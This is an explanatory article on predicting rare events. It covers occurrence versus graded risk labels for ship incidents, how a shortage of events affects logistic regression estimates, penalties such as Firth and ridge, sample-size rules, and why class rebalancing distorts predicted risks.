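# Predicting Rare Events: Occurrence Labels, Class Imbalance and Graded Risk Levels

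## What is an occurrence label, and what is said against it?

Rare-event prediction, a part of statistics and machine learning, estimates how likely an uncommon outcome is for a particular ship, patient, customer or country. Most of these outcomes are harms, such as shipwrecks, suicides, frauds and wars. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) sorts data sets by their event fraction, the share of units that have the event. It calls events extremely rare below 1%, very rare from 1% to 5%, and moderately rare from 5% to 10%. These boundaries are conventions, since nothing in the mathematics changes at 1%, but they give a sense of scale.

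A predictive model is trained on past records. Each record describes one unit, such as a ship, on one date. It contains features, which are the model's inputs, and a label, which is the outcome to be predicted. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the past labels as closely as possible. The trained model can then use a new unit's features to predict its unknown outcome.

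The obvious label for an accident or a death is an occurrence label, which is 1 if the event happened to the unit within a stated period and 0 if it did not. Someone still has to decide what counts as the event, and much depends on that decision.

### Logistic regression

The standard model for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression, which works with odds. If an event has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. The logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, can be any number, negative or positive. That makes it a convenient thing to set equal to a weighted sum of features:

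$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the features and the $\beta$s are the coefficients that training has to find. Solving for the probability gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k)}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. A straight line through the 0s and 1s has no such protection and can produce "probabilities" below zero. The coefficients also have a simple reading: raising $x_j$ by one unit, with the other features fixed, multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_j}$.

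Training chooses the coefficients by maximum likelihood. Any set of coefficients gives each past record a probability $p$ of the event. The likelihood is the product of $p$ for every record that had the event and $1-p$ for every record that did not, and training picks the coefficients that make it largest. If the model includes the constant $\beta_0$, the fitted probabilities on the training records add up to the number of events, so their average equals the event fraction.

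Zhou (2026), in *Classification (ISL 4)*, a set of university course notes, works through a case with a fairly rare label. Of 10,000 credit-card customers in a teaching data set, 333 defaulted, an event fraction of 3.3%. The features are the card balance and the income, both in dollars, and whether the customer is a student (1 or 0). The fitted model is

$$\text{log-odds} = -10.869 + 0.005737 \times \text{balance} + 0.000003033 \times \text{income} - 0.6468 \times \text{student}$$

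A student with a balance of \$1,500 and an income of \$40,000 has log-odds of −10.869 + 8.606 + 0.121 − 0.647 = −2.789. The odds are $e^{-2.789} = 0.0615$, about 1 to 16, and the probability is 0.0615/1.0615 = 0.058. Another \$100 of balance multiplies the odds by about 1.77 and raises the probability to 0.098.

Each customer in the data is labeled only as having defaulted or not, and the model arrives at 0.058 by pooling many customers. Coarse labels therefore do not force coarse predictions, which is easy to forget when people criticize occurrence labels as crude.

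### Ship records and three ways to label them

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) state the objection to occurrence labels particularly clearly in *Exploring Key Factors for Long-Term Vessel Incident Risk Prediction*. They used data from RightShip, a company that sets benchmarks for the shipping industry. Their features include the ship's dimensions and up to five years of its history: earlier incidents, deficiencies that port inspectors found, detentions in port, distances sailed, and the record of the managing company and the flag state. To label the following year, they gave each incident points for severity, added up the points, and sorted the totals into three levels.

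| Level in the following year | Ship records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low (no incident) | 125,892 | 95.62% |
| Medium total severity | 5,226 | 3.97% |
| High total severity | 534 | 0.41% |
| All | 131,652 | 100% |

Each of the 131,652 records is a snapshot of one ship on one date, although Chen and colleagues' abstract describes them as vessels. They recorded the fleet on four dates, six months apart, from July 2020 to January 2022, with at most 37,382 ships on any date. One ship can therefore supply four records. Each label covers the following year, so one incident can also turn two of a ship's records into events. The table's medium and high rows hold 5,760 records, but the number of separate incidents is probably well below that.

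Such data could support two occurrence labels. An any-event label is yes if any incident happened, however minor. That makes 5,760 records positive, or 4.4%, which is "very rare" on the scale above. A severe-event label is yes only if a severe incident happened. The 534 high records, or 0.4%, give only a rough idea of how many records would be positive, because a run of minor incidents can also put a ship in the high level. At that rate, the event is extremely rare.

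An any-event label gives more than ten times as many positive records as a severe-event label, but it relies on companies reporting minor incidents consistently. If a careful company reports every scrape and a careless one reports none, a model trained on this label could rank the careful company's ships as the more dangerous. *Exploration of machine learning algorithms for maritime risk applications* (Knapp and Van de Velden, 2021) left out the less serious incidents because of under-reporting, even though it had 721,767 training observations on the world fleet and combined four sources of incident reports. It used only severe-event labels for training, one for all serious and very serious incidents together and others for particular kinds such as pollution, fire or collision.

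Chen and colleagues instead chose a graded risk level, which has three or more ordered levels. Splitting the records at a cut-off, the boundary between two adjacent levels, produces an occurrence label. A split between low and medium gives the any-event label, and a split between medium and high gives an occurrence label for the high level. The levels can't be recovered from a yes-or-no label.

The order of the levels also matters, but the levels don't measure the distance between them. Zhou gives the example of an emergency patient who may have had a stroke, a drug overdose or an epileptic seizure. Coding these as 1, 2 and 3 would imply an order and equal steps between conditions that have neither. Risk levels for ships do have an order, but the step from low to medium may not equal the step from medium to high.

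The phrase "risk level" can also mislead, because the level describes what happened in the year, not how likely it was to happen. A badly run ship that gets through the year by luck is labelled "low", just as its occurrence label would be 0.

### How to judge a model

Discrimination is how well a model ranks units with the event above units without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random unit with the event gets a higher prediction than a random unit without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Zhou's default model scores 0.95.

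Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 5% of the ships with a predicted risk of 5% will have an incident.

A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. But surgeons often use a threshold of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery, and after the division no woman would reach it. Conversely, a model that gives every ship record the same 4.4% risk of an incident matches the overall frequency perfectly but has an AUC of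 0.5.

Feature selection means using the data to choose which features a model keeps. In logistic regression, dropping a feature means setting its coefficient to zero, which can change what the other coefficients mean. Zhou's students default more often than other customers overall because they carry higher balances, but less often than others with the same balance. Without balance in the model, being a student would appear to raise the risk of default instead of lowering it.

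Statisticians disagree about whether to use the data to choose features. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, the protocol for a simulation study, reports that some authors generally warn against it, while others accept it if the sample is large and the analyst also checks the stability of the selection. For logistic regression, the measure of a large sample is events per variable, the number of records with the less frequent outcome divided by the number of candidate features. Zhou's model has 333 events for three features, or 111 per feature. Knapp and Van de Velden evaluated 588 variables and categories, so the 534 high ship records would give less than one event per candidate.

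### The case against the occurrence label

Chen and colleagues argue against a label that records only whether a ship had any incident, or had one of a particular severity. Because incidents are rare, they write, such a label "might reduce prediction accuracy" and could also change which features the analyst selects. They therefore predict the risk level instead.

This cautious sentence gives a reason for a design choice in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which compare two ways of selecting features, both on the graded label. They published the peer-reviewed version in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* in January 2025. The reasoning combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false, but it sounds natural enough that a reader could easily take it as established.

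One objection is that an occurrence label makes the predictions worse. Accuracy, in the narrow sense of the share of correct yes-or-no calls, is a poor test of this because rarity inflates it. Zhou's model, which predicts "yes" at probabilities above 0.5, is right for 97.3% of customers, but predicting "no" for everybody would be right for 96.7%, and the model misses 228 of the 333 defaulters. It is more useful to ask whether the label makes the model rank cases less well or give probabilities that are too high or too low. Rarity does not rule out a useful ranking. Knapp and Van de Velden tested their severe-event models on all of 2020, a year they had kept out of training, and found that targeting the riskiest tenth of ships would do 2.7 to 4.9 times better than picking ships at random. Their results cannot show whether a graded label would have done better. That would require two models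 with the same records and features but different labels, scored on the same outcome.

Another claim is that an occurrence label harms feature selection. Chen and colleagues write only that it might "influence" the results. That is nearly certain, because the features that separate ships with any incident from ships with none need not be the ones that separate disasters from minor incidents. The influence is harmful only if the label leads to the wrong features for the question at hand, or to a selection that changes erratically with each new sample of data. Chen and colleagues later name a mechanism for harm, arguing that when one class is far larger than the others, selection methods tend to favour features that identify the large class and overlook those that matter for the small ones. But they are describing their own data after grading, not data with occurrence labels.

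Sorting outcomes into levels, the proposed remedy, does not create any events. The same 5,760 records have incidents whether the label has two values or three, and 95.6% of the records are still in one class. The smallest class shrinks from 5,760 records under the any-event label to 534 at the high level. Chen and colleagues rebalanced the graded data before training, cutting the low records to 9,500 and raising the high ones to 1,445, but still attributed their models' modest performance to the rarity of incidents.

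The information that grading can add depends on the label it replaces. If that label marks any event, grading adds which 534 event records were the worst. If it marks only severe events, grading distinguishes the 5,226 medium records from non-events. Those medium records help to estimate the risk of severe incidents only to the extent that the same features lead to both medium and severe incidents.

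## What does a shortage of events do to estimated risks?

A shortage of events makes estimated risks imprecise, and what counts is the number of events, far more than the event fraction. A logistic regression with a single yes-or-no feature is small enough to show why. Suppose the feature records whether a ship is more than 20 years old. Its coefficient is then the log odds ratio, the logarithm of the old ships' odds of an incident divided by the other ships' odds. If $a$ old ships and $c$ other ships had an incident, while $b$ and $d$ had none, maximum likelihood estimates the log odds ratio as $\log(ad/bc)$, with a standard error of

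$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{d}}$$

The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically be from the true value if someone drew the data again. An interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value in about 95% of such draws.

When events are rare, $1/b$ and $1/d$ are close to zero, and the two event counts make up nearly the whole sum. Three invented fleets, each half old and half newer, show the effect:

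| Incidents (old, newer) | Ships in each group | Event fraction | Standard error | Odds ratio, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 7 | 500 | 2% | 0.47 | 1.88 (0.74 to 4.75) |
| 130 and 70 | 5,000 | 2% | 0.15 | 1.88 (1.40 to 2.52) |
| 13 and 7 | 50,000 | 0.02% | 0.47 | 1.86 (0.74 to 4.66) |

The second fleet has the same event fraction as the first but ten times the events, and its standard error is about a third as large. The third fleet has a hundredth of the first one's event fraction and almost exactly the same standard error, so its 99,000 extra ships added almost no precision. The first and third fleets each have too few events to tell whether old ships are a quarter safer than newer ones or more than four times as dangerous.

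The formula follows from a more general one. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses the general formula to explain why events carry more information than non-events. A record with event probability $\pi$ contributes $\pi(1-\pi)$ to the information about the coefficients. For the old ships these contributions add up to $ab/(a+b)$, whose reciprocal is $1/a + 1/b$, and the same calculation applies to the other group. When $\pi$ is small, $\pi(1-\pi)$ is nearly $\pi$, so the total information is roughly the number of events. If the event becomes rarer while the number of records stays fixed, the number of events falls toward zero and the error grows without bound.

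According to Allison's *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012), 20 events in 1,000 records are a problem, but 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty, though the event rate is 2% in both cases. When a reader with two events among 214 records asked for a method, Allison replied that "sometimes you just have to give up".

The number of events determines the *relative* error of an estimated risk, while the absolute error also depends on how small the risk is. With 20 events in 1,000 records, the estimated average risk is 2%, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. With 20 events in 100,000 records, the estimate is 0.02%, with a standard error of 0.0045 percentage points. In both cases the standard error is 22% of the estimate.

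### Are rare risks also too low?

King and Zeng, who studied war, are best known for warning that logistic regression can "sharply underestimate the probability of rare events". Suppose five pairs of countries in the data went to war, and a model scores every pair on how war-prone it looks. We can estimate how high a peaceful pair can score quite well from the thousands of peaceful pairs, but we can't estimate how low a warring pair can score nearly as well from five wars, because the lowest of five scores is almost always above the lowest possible score. The model therefore sets the boundary between war and peace too high and underestimates the probability of war.

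To show how large the effect is, they work out the bias of the constant $\beta_0$ in a model with one feature whose coefficient is fixed at 1:

$$E(\hat\beta_0 - \beta_0) \approx \frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of records and $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of the event. Their appendix calls a step in the derivation "a very rough approximation" and limits the formula's use to interpretation. The formula is still a sound guide to size, because the usual expansion for a model with no features gives the same expression.

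For 20 events in 1,000 records, the formula gives a bias of −0.48/19.6, or −0.0245. For 20 events in 100,000 records, it gives −0.0250. With rare events, the bias is about −1/(2 × events) and the standard error of the constant is about 1/√events, which is 0.22 for 20 events. The bias is therefore about a ninth of the standard error. It makes the estimated odds 2.5% too low, while the 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.55 times the estimate. Quadrupling the events quarters the bias but only halves the standard error, so variance accounts for an even larger share of the error as data accumulate.

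Simulations with several features give similar results. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) fitted models to artificial data with a true coefficient of 0.69. With six to ten events per feature, maximum likelihood overestimated the coefficient by 0.07 on average, but a typical single estimate was off by about 0.41.

Maximum likelihood cannot underestimate every risk in the training data, because the fitted probabilities average to the event fraction. If the constant is too low, the other coefficients tend to be too large, so low risks are typically underestimated and high risks overestimated.

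King and Zeng's preferred remedy removes the bias in the coefficients, then averages each prediction over the coefficient values that remain plausible. The averaging pulls every probability towards 0.5. For a model with no features and 20 events in 1,000, removing the bias raises the estimated risk from 2.00% to 2.05%, and the averaging raises it to about 2.10%. The original estimate was already right on average over repeated samples, so the remedy biases it upwards. King and Zeng accept this because in their simulations the remedy removes more error than the bias adds.

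With 30 events in 20,000 simulated records, the risks estimated by their method and by ordinary logistic regression differed by up to 1.8 percentage points, which is large for an event with a frequency of 0.15%. However, this is the largest difference at any point within five standard deviations of the feature's average, a range that includes values almost no record has.

### Why collect all the events and only some of the non-events?

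If events carry most of the information, a researcher who pays for each record should spend the money on events. King and Zeng advise collecting all of them and seldom more than two to five times as many non-events. Beyond that, extra non-events reduce the standard error only slightly. For a feature with a modest effect, $k$ non-events per event give a standard error about $\sqrt{1+1/k}$ times what unlimited non-events would give. That is 41% larger with one non-event per event, 22% larger with two and 10% larger with five.

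Their data had 303,814 records, each covering a pair of countries in one year, and in 1,042 of them the pair was at war. Keeping all the war records and 5,210 peaceful ones would leave 6,252, about 2% of the total, and raise standard errors by roughly a tenth. The money saved could pay for better features, such as leaders' perceptions, that nobody could gather for 300,000 records.

A model trained on such a sample greatly overestimates the risk, since a sixth of its records are wars, but the repair is easy. Keeping only some of the non-events multiplies every pair's odds of war by the same factor, whatever its features. The coefficients of the features therefore stay as they are, and only the constant is wrong. King and Zeng correct it by subtracting

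$$\log\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the event fraction in the population and $\bar y$ the event fraction in the sample. For the 6,252 records the term is log(290.6 × 0.2), or 4.06. Without this correction, the model would multiply the odds of every war by 58.

Adjusting the constant works only if the non-events are chosen without regard to their features. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver-cancer patients from one hospital with healthy people from the whole country. The two groups differ in having cancer and also in how readily they see a doctor, and no adjustment of the constant can correct for the second difference. The argument for sampling non-events also rests on the cost of collecting records, so it gives no reason to discard non-events already on file, as some forms of rebalancing do.

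### When the coefficient runs to infinity

With few events, maximum likelihood can fail to produce an estimate. Suppose every ship with an incident is older than every ship without one, a pattern statisticians call separation. A larger coefficient for age then always fits the data better, because it pushes the fitted probabilities closer to 1 for the ships with incidents and closer to 0 for the rest. The likelihood therefore has no maximum.

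Partial separation is more common with rare events. If 30 ships sail under one flag and none has an incident, the estimated coefficient for that flag heads towards minus infinity. This doesn't mean the flag is safe, because at an event fraction of 2%, 30 ordinary ships would go a year without an incident more than half the time.

Software does not always detect separation. It raises the likelihood in steps and stops when the gains become small, so the coefficient it reports for separated data depends on its stopping rule. In one of van Smeden and colleagues' 2016 simulations, each data set had just four events and four non-events, and the true coefficient was 1.39. The apparent bias of maximum likelihood ranged from 0.19 to 41.3, depending only on the stopping rule and on how they identified and removed separated data sets. A fitted probability of exactly 0 or 1 is a sign of separation or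 something close to it, as *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) argues from simulations with three features, 100 records and an event probability of 1%.

**Firth's penalty**, the best-known remedy, adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. This term falls without limit as the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1, which keeps the coefficients finite. With two groups, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a record to each of the four cells of the table, so the flag with no incidents among 30 ships gets a risk of 0.5/31, or 1.6%, instead of zero. In van Smeden and colleagues' simulations with six to ten events per feature, the penalty removed nearly all the bias and cut the typical error of a coefficient from 0.41 to 0.35.

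The cost shows up in the predicted risks. Half of the added records are events, so when events are rare the average prediction is too high. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth’s logistic regression with rare events*, demonstrate this with 100 people without a risk factor, five of whom have the event, and five people with it, one of whom has the event:

| Method | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Average |
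|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% |
| Firth, constant refitted | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| Firth, added records marked by an extra feature | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

The last two rows show two corrections from Puhr and colleagues. One refits the constant after the penalty has set the other coefficients. The other adds a variable that marks the artificial records. Both restore the average predicted risk, but they give different risks for the small group, where Firth's penalty has *raised* the odds ratio from 4.75 to 5.79. That difference means little, because an exact 95% interval for one event among five people runs from 0.5% to 72%.

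The overestimate from Firth's method grows with the number of features. Puhr and colleagues show that the penalty adds half an event for each coefficient, including the constant. A model with nine features and 20 events therefore behaves roughly as if it had 25 events, which makes its average estimated risk about a quarter too high. With 534 events, the same model's average would be only about 1% too high. King and Zeng's averaged estimator has exactly twice the average bias of Firth's method. Refitting the constant takes almost no extra work, and *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) combines it with Firth's method as a fallback for trials in which ordinary logistic regression fails.

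**Ridge regression** puts all features on a common scale, then subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood. This penalizes large coefficients, so none can grow without limit. The analyst usually chooses the multiple by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on nine tenths of the records, testing it on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth and keeping the value that predicts best. The penalty excludes the constant, so the average predicted risk still matches the observed event rate.

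Ridge can distort the spread of the predicted risks. Statisticians measure this with the calibration slope, which they get by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's predicted log-odds in new data. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, usually because the model has fitted noise, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. Suppose the average log-odds is −4, a risk of 1.8%, and the average prediction is right. A ship with a predicted risk of 12% then has a true risk of about 10% if the slope is 0.9, and about 17% if the slope is 1.2.

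van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, in *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*, compared nine ways of building a model in 4,032 simulated scenarios, with 5,000 data sets for each. Among the penalties, ridge ranked the cases best and had the smallest errors in individual risks. It was also the only method whose calibration slopes were consistently above 1. So a user who wants a ranking or a low average error has good reason to choose ridge, while someone who acts only on the highest risks should check whether ridge has pulled them down. These scenarios had event fractions between 6% and 50%, and the researchers themselves warn against carrying the results over to much rarer events.

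Both penalties reduce variance by adding a chosen bias, which is reasonable because variance is the larger problem, but they add no information. A tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many other tables, might supply information from elsewhere. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tests this possibility in simulations where the true risks are known, including a case with 200 patients and about six events, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

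### How many events are enough?

The traditional minimum is ten events per candidate feature, a rule that goes back to a 1996 simulation study by Peduzzi and colleagues. Of two later simulation studies, one found serious problems mainly at two to four events per feature, but the other found them even above ten.

In 2016, van Smeden and colleagues traced much of the conflict to separation. Researchers usually drop separated data sets from a simulation, and the feature tends to look strongest in those data sets. Dropping them can make maximum likelihood look less biased than it is, or biased in the other direction. The three studies had also used different effect sizes, numbers of features and numbers of records. Van Smeden and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the rule was weak.

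In the later simulations, events per feature explained only 29% to 43% of the variation across scenarios in the error of predicted risks, while the number of records, the event fraction and the number of features together explained 94% to 99%. These results need not conflict with the example of the three fleets, because the simulations measured *absolute* error, which shrinks as the risks shrink. Ten events per feature also doesn't guarantee accuracy. With 400 records, 100 events and eight features (12.5 events per feature), the simulations imply that an ordinary model's risks miss the true ones by 4.5 percentage points on average, and a ridge model's by 3.8.

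Riley and colleagues replaced the rule in 2019 with calculations tailored to each problem. As Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, summarize them, the sample must be large enough to keep overfitting small, to give a reliable estimate of the model's overall fit and to pin down the average risk. The condition on overfitting usually demands the most data. For $p$ features and a target calibration slope $S$, usually 0.9, it requires

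$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\log(1 - R^2_{CS}/S)}$$

records, where $R^2_{CS}$ is a measure of fit that the researcher has to guess in advance. Behind this lies a simple approximation, that the slope falls short of 1 by $p$ divided by the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood from including the features. A slope of 0.9 therefore needs ten units of that statistic per feature. A strong feature earns them from fewer events than a weak one.

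With an event fraction of 2%, and under a standard assumption that converts the AUC into $R^2_{CS}$, the formula gives a minimum of about 17 events per feature at an AUC of 0.7, 7 at 0.8 and 3 at 0.9. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, report that the sample may need to be 20% larger than the formula gives at an AUC of 0.8 and twice as large at 0.9, and they propose a correction. With the full increases, the minimums become roughly 17, 8 and 6, so the old rule of ten events per feature is too low for weak models and somewhat high for strong ones.

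Pavlou and colleagues' more important revision accounts for variation between data sets. Riley's calculation aims for an average slope of 0.9 over many possible data sets, but a researcher has only one. In simulations with an AUC of 0.7 and an event fraction of 10%, Pavlou and colleagues gave each model enough data for an average slope of 0.9. A model with 12 features then had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 in about 73% of data sets, but a model with four features did so in only 54%. Smaller models need less data to reach the average target, so their slopes vary more from one data set to another. Raising the four-feature model's 54% to 80% took 2.7 times as many records, or roughly 50 events per feature instead of 18 or 19. With 18 or more features, reaching the average slope and reaching 80% required similar amounts of data.

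Shamsutdinova and colleagues likewise distinguish between a target met on average and one met by most data sets, and offer software that finds the required sample size by simulation for any kind of model. They found that the required size still varied substantially between methods, performance measures and types of model, so no single number has replaced ten events per feature, which is partly why the old rule survives. *Prediction of revision adenoidectomy in pediatric patients*, a recent clinical study, went back to that rule instead of using the new formulas because its researchers expected a very high AUC. They cited evidence that Riley's formula gives too small a sample size when the AUC is high. That is a reason to use a larger sample than the formula gives, but it doesn't support the older rule.

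How many features Chen and colleagues' ship records can support depends on the label. At 17 events per feature, the 534 records at the high level would allow about 31 candidate features, and the 5,760 records with any incident would allow about 340. Both figures are too high because the records overlap.

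## Is class imbalance itself a problem, and does rebalancing help?

The number of events limits how precisely a model can estimate risks, but many machine-learning researchers also consider the ratio of events to non-events a problem. They call this problem class imbalance and often treat it by rebalancing, which means changing the training data until events and non-events are about equally common. The best-known rebalancing method, SMOTE, dates from 2002. By November 2026, 34,416 works had cited it, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026).

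### Why imbalance looks harmful

When an event is rare, a training method that minimizes the number of wrong answers can make few errors by never predicting the event. On the mammography data that motivated SMOTE, a decision tree, which sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, was about 97% accurate, while always predicting the common class would have been 97.68% accurate. Zhou's credit-card model has the same weakness.

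van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, started much of the current debate by arguing that the trouble lies in the score. Logistic regression maximizes the likelihood and does not count wrong answers. If 1% of ships of some kind have an accident, the likelihood is highest when the model gives those ships a risk of 1%, so the model gains nothing by ignoring the accidents. The events disappear only when someone turns the probabilities into yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. Few ships have a risk above 50%, so "no" is the right answer for nearly all of them if the question is whether an accident is more likely than not.

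In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with an event fraction of 1%, models with a 0.5 threshold detected a median of 0% of the events, even though the features could rank cases with an AUC of about 0.75.

### Moving the threshold

The right threshold depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a missed accident costs $C_m$ and a needless inspection costs $C_f$. For a ship with risk $p$, skipping the inspection costs $pC_m$ on average, and inspecting costs $(1-p)C_f$. Inspecting is cheaper when

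$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

The best probability threshold for ordering an inspection is 0.5 only if a missed accident and a needless inspection are equally bad. If missing an accident is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1. Missing a rare harm is usually much worse than taking a precaution against it, so 0.5 is seldom a sensible choice. An authority that can inspect only a tenth of the fleet doesn't need a threshold, because it can inspect the ships with the highest predicted risks.

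van den Goorbergh and colleagues tried this on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, of whom 658 (20%) had a malignant one. They trained models on 2,695 of the women and tested them on the other 674. At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the untouched data caught about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 0.192, the event fraction in the training data. They also trained models on rebalanced data and kept the threshold at 0.5. Both approaches caught between 69% and 75% of the malignant tumours and cleared between 74% and 78% of the benign ones. The similarity is no coincidence, as the arithmetic of rebalancing shows.

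### Four ways to rebalance

Take 10,000 ship records, 100 of them with an accident.

Random undersampling keeps the 100 events and a random 100 of the 9,900 non-events. The model then has 200 records to learn from.

Random oversampling keeps every record and draws events again, with replacement, until there are 9,900. The training set grows to 19,800 records but still describes only 100 accidents. A standard error calculated from this enlarged data set would be far too small, because it would be based on 9,900 events instead of 100.

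SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, invents new events between the real ones. It picks a real event $\mathbf{x}_i$, finds the five other events with the most similar features, picks one of them, $\mathbf{x}_j$, at random, and places a new event at a random point on the line between the two:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x}_i + \lambda(\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_i), \qquad \lambda \sim U(0,1)$$

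Suppose two similar ships had accidents, one 20 years old with 4 inspection deficiencies and the other 28 years old with 10. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, SMOTE creates a ship 22 years old with 5.5 deficiencies and labels it as having had an accident. No ship has half a deficiency, and nobody knows whether a ship like that would have had an accident.

Class weights change the training objective and leave the records unchanged. In logistic regression, a weight of 99 on events multiplies each event's contribution to the log-likelihood by 99. This gives the same coefficients as including every event 99 times in the data, without the randomness of oversampling.

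### How balancing changes the predicted risks

Suppose undersampling keeps every event and a share $\beta$ of the non-events, chosen at random. Among records with the same features, the number of events stays the same and the number of non-events falls to $\beta$ times what it was. The odds of an event in the new data are therefore

$$\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the true risk and $p_s$ the risk in the balanced data. Taking logarithms adds the constant $\ln(1/\beta)$ to the log-odds of every unit, whatever its features. With an event fraction of 1%, there are 99 non-events per event, so balancing requires $\beta = 1/99$ and adds $\ln 99$, about 4.6. Oversampling and class weights multiply the events by 99 instead, which changes the odds by the same factor.

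| True risk | Risk after balancing (event fraction 1%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 92% |

After the classes are rebalanced, a ship of average risk gets a prediction of 50%. Every log-odds rises by the same amount, so the ranking does not change and, in principle, neither does the AUC. King and Zeng's correction for a sample with extra events subtracts that amount.

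The formula also explains the ovarian result. A balanced model predicts more than 50% exactly when the true risk exceeds the event fraction $\tau$, so using it with a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to using an ordinary model with a threshold of $\tau$. By the cost formula, that threshold suits someone who considers a missed event $(1-\tau)/\tau$ times as bad as a false alarm. For Chen and colleagues' ship records, this ratio would be about 22 after balancing the any-event label and about 246 after balancing a label for the high level. These ratios depend on how often incidents happen, not on how harmful missed events and false alarms are.

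The derivation requires resampling to be random within each class. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) proves that random undersampling leaves the distribution of features within each class unchanged on average. SMOTE changes the distribution of features among events, so it can distort the risks in ways that a single constant does not describe.

### What happened when researchers compared the methods

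van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,000 training sets for each. The scenarios had 2,500 or 5,000 records, between 3 and 24 features, and event fractions of 1%, 10% or 30%. On each training set they fitted ordinary and ridge logistic regression, with no rebalancing and with undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, and they tested the models on 100,000 new records.

Models trained on the original data never had a lower median AUC than models trained on rebalanced data. Undersampling often lowered the median AUC, as expected of a method that discards data. With 2,500 records and 1% events, undersampling left 25 events and 25 non-events to estimate 24 coefficients, and separation occurred in ordinary logistic regression.

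The researchers measured the distortion with the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. The median intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03 for untouched data. For rebalanced data it was −4.5 or lower at an event fraction of 1%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The formula gives −4.6, −2.2 and −0.85 for these fractions.

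These results cover only logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to six algorithms. They trained each one without rebalancing and with each of four rebalancing methods, then tested the resulting 30 models in 18 scenarios with 2,000 data sets each. The table shows the median AUC for four of the algorithms at an event fraction of 2%, with eight features and 1,797 training records, about 36 of them events.

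| Algorithm | Untouched data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

A support vector machine draws a boundary between the two classes, a random forest averages many decision trees, and XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

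Rebalancing helped two of these algorithms, the support vector machine by a large margin, but it only raised them to or near the AUC of 0.84 that logistic regression reached without rebalancing. Carriero and colleagues simulated their data to have an AUC of 0.85, and logistic regression came within 0.01 of that, so the data suited it. It might have done worse on data with complicated interactions between features, and a gain for the random forest would then have mattered more.

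Nearly every rebalanced model overestimated the risks when events were rarer than non-events. The main exception was a random forest with random oversampling, which often stayed well calibrated in the simulations. Carriero and colleagues also trained the same 30 models to predict death within 90 days among 34,098 intensive-care patients, 17% of whom died. Every rebalanced model, including this one, overestimated the risk, and a random forest trained on data that had not been rebalanced had the best AUC.

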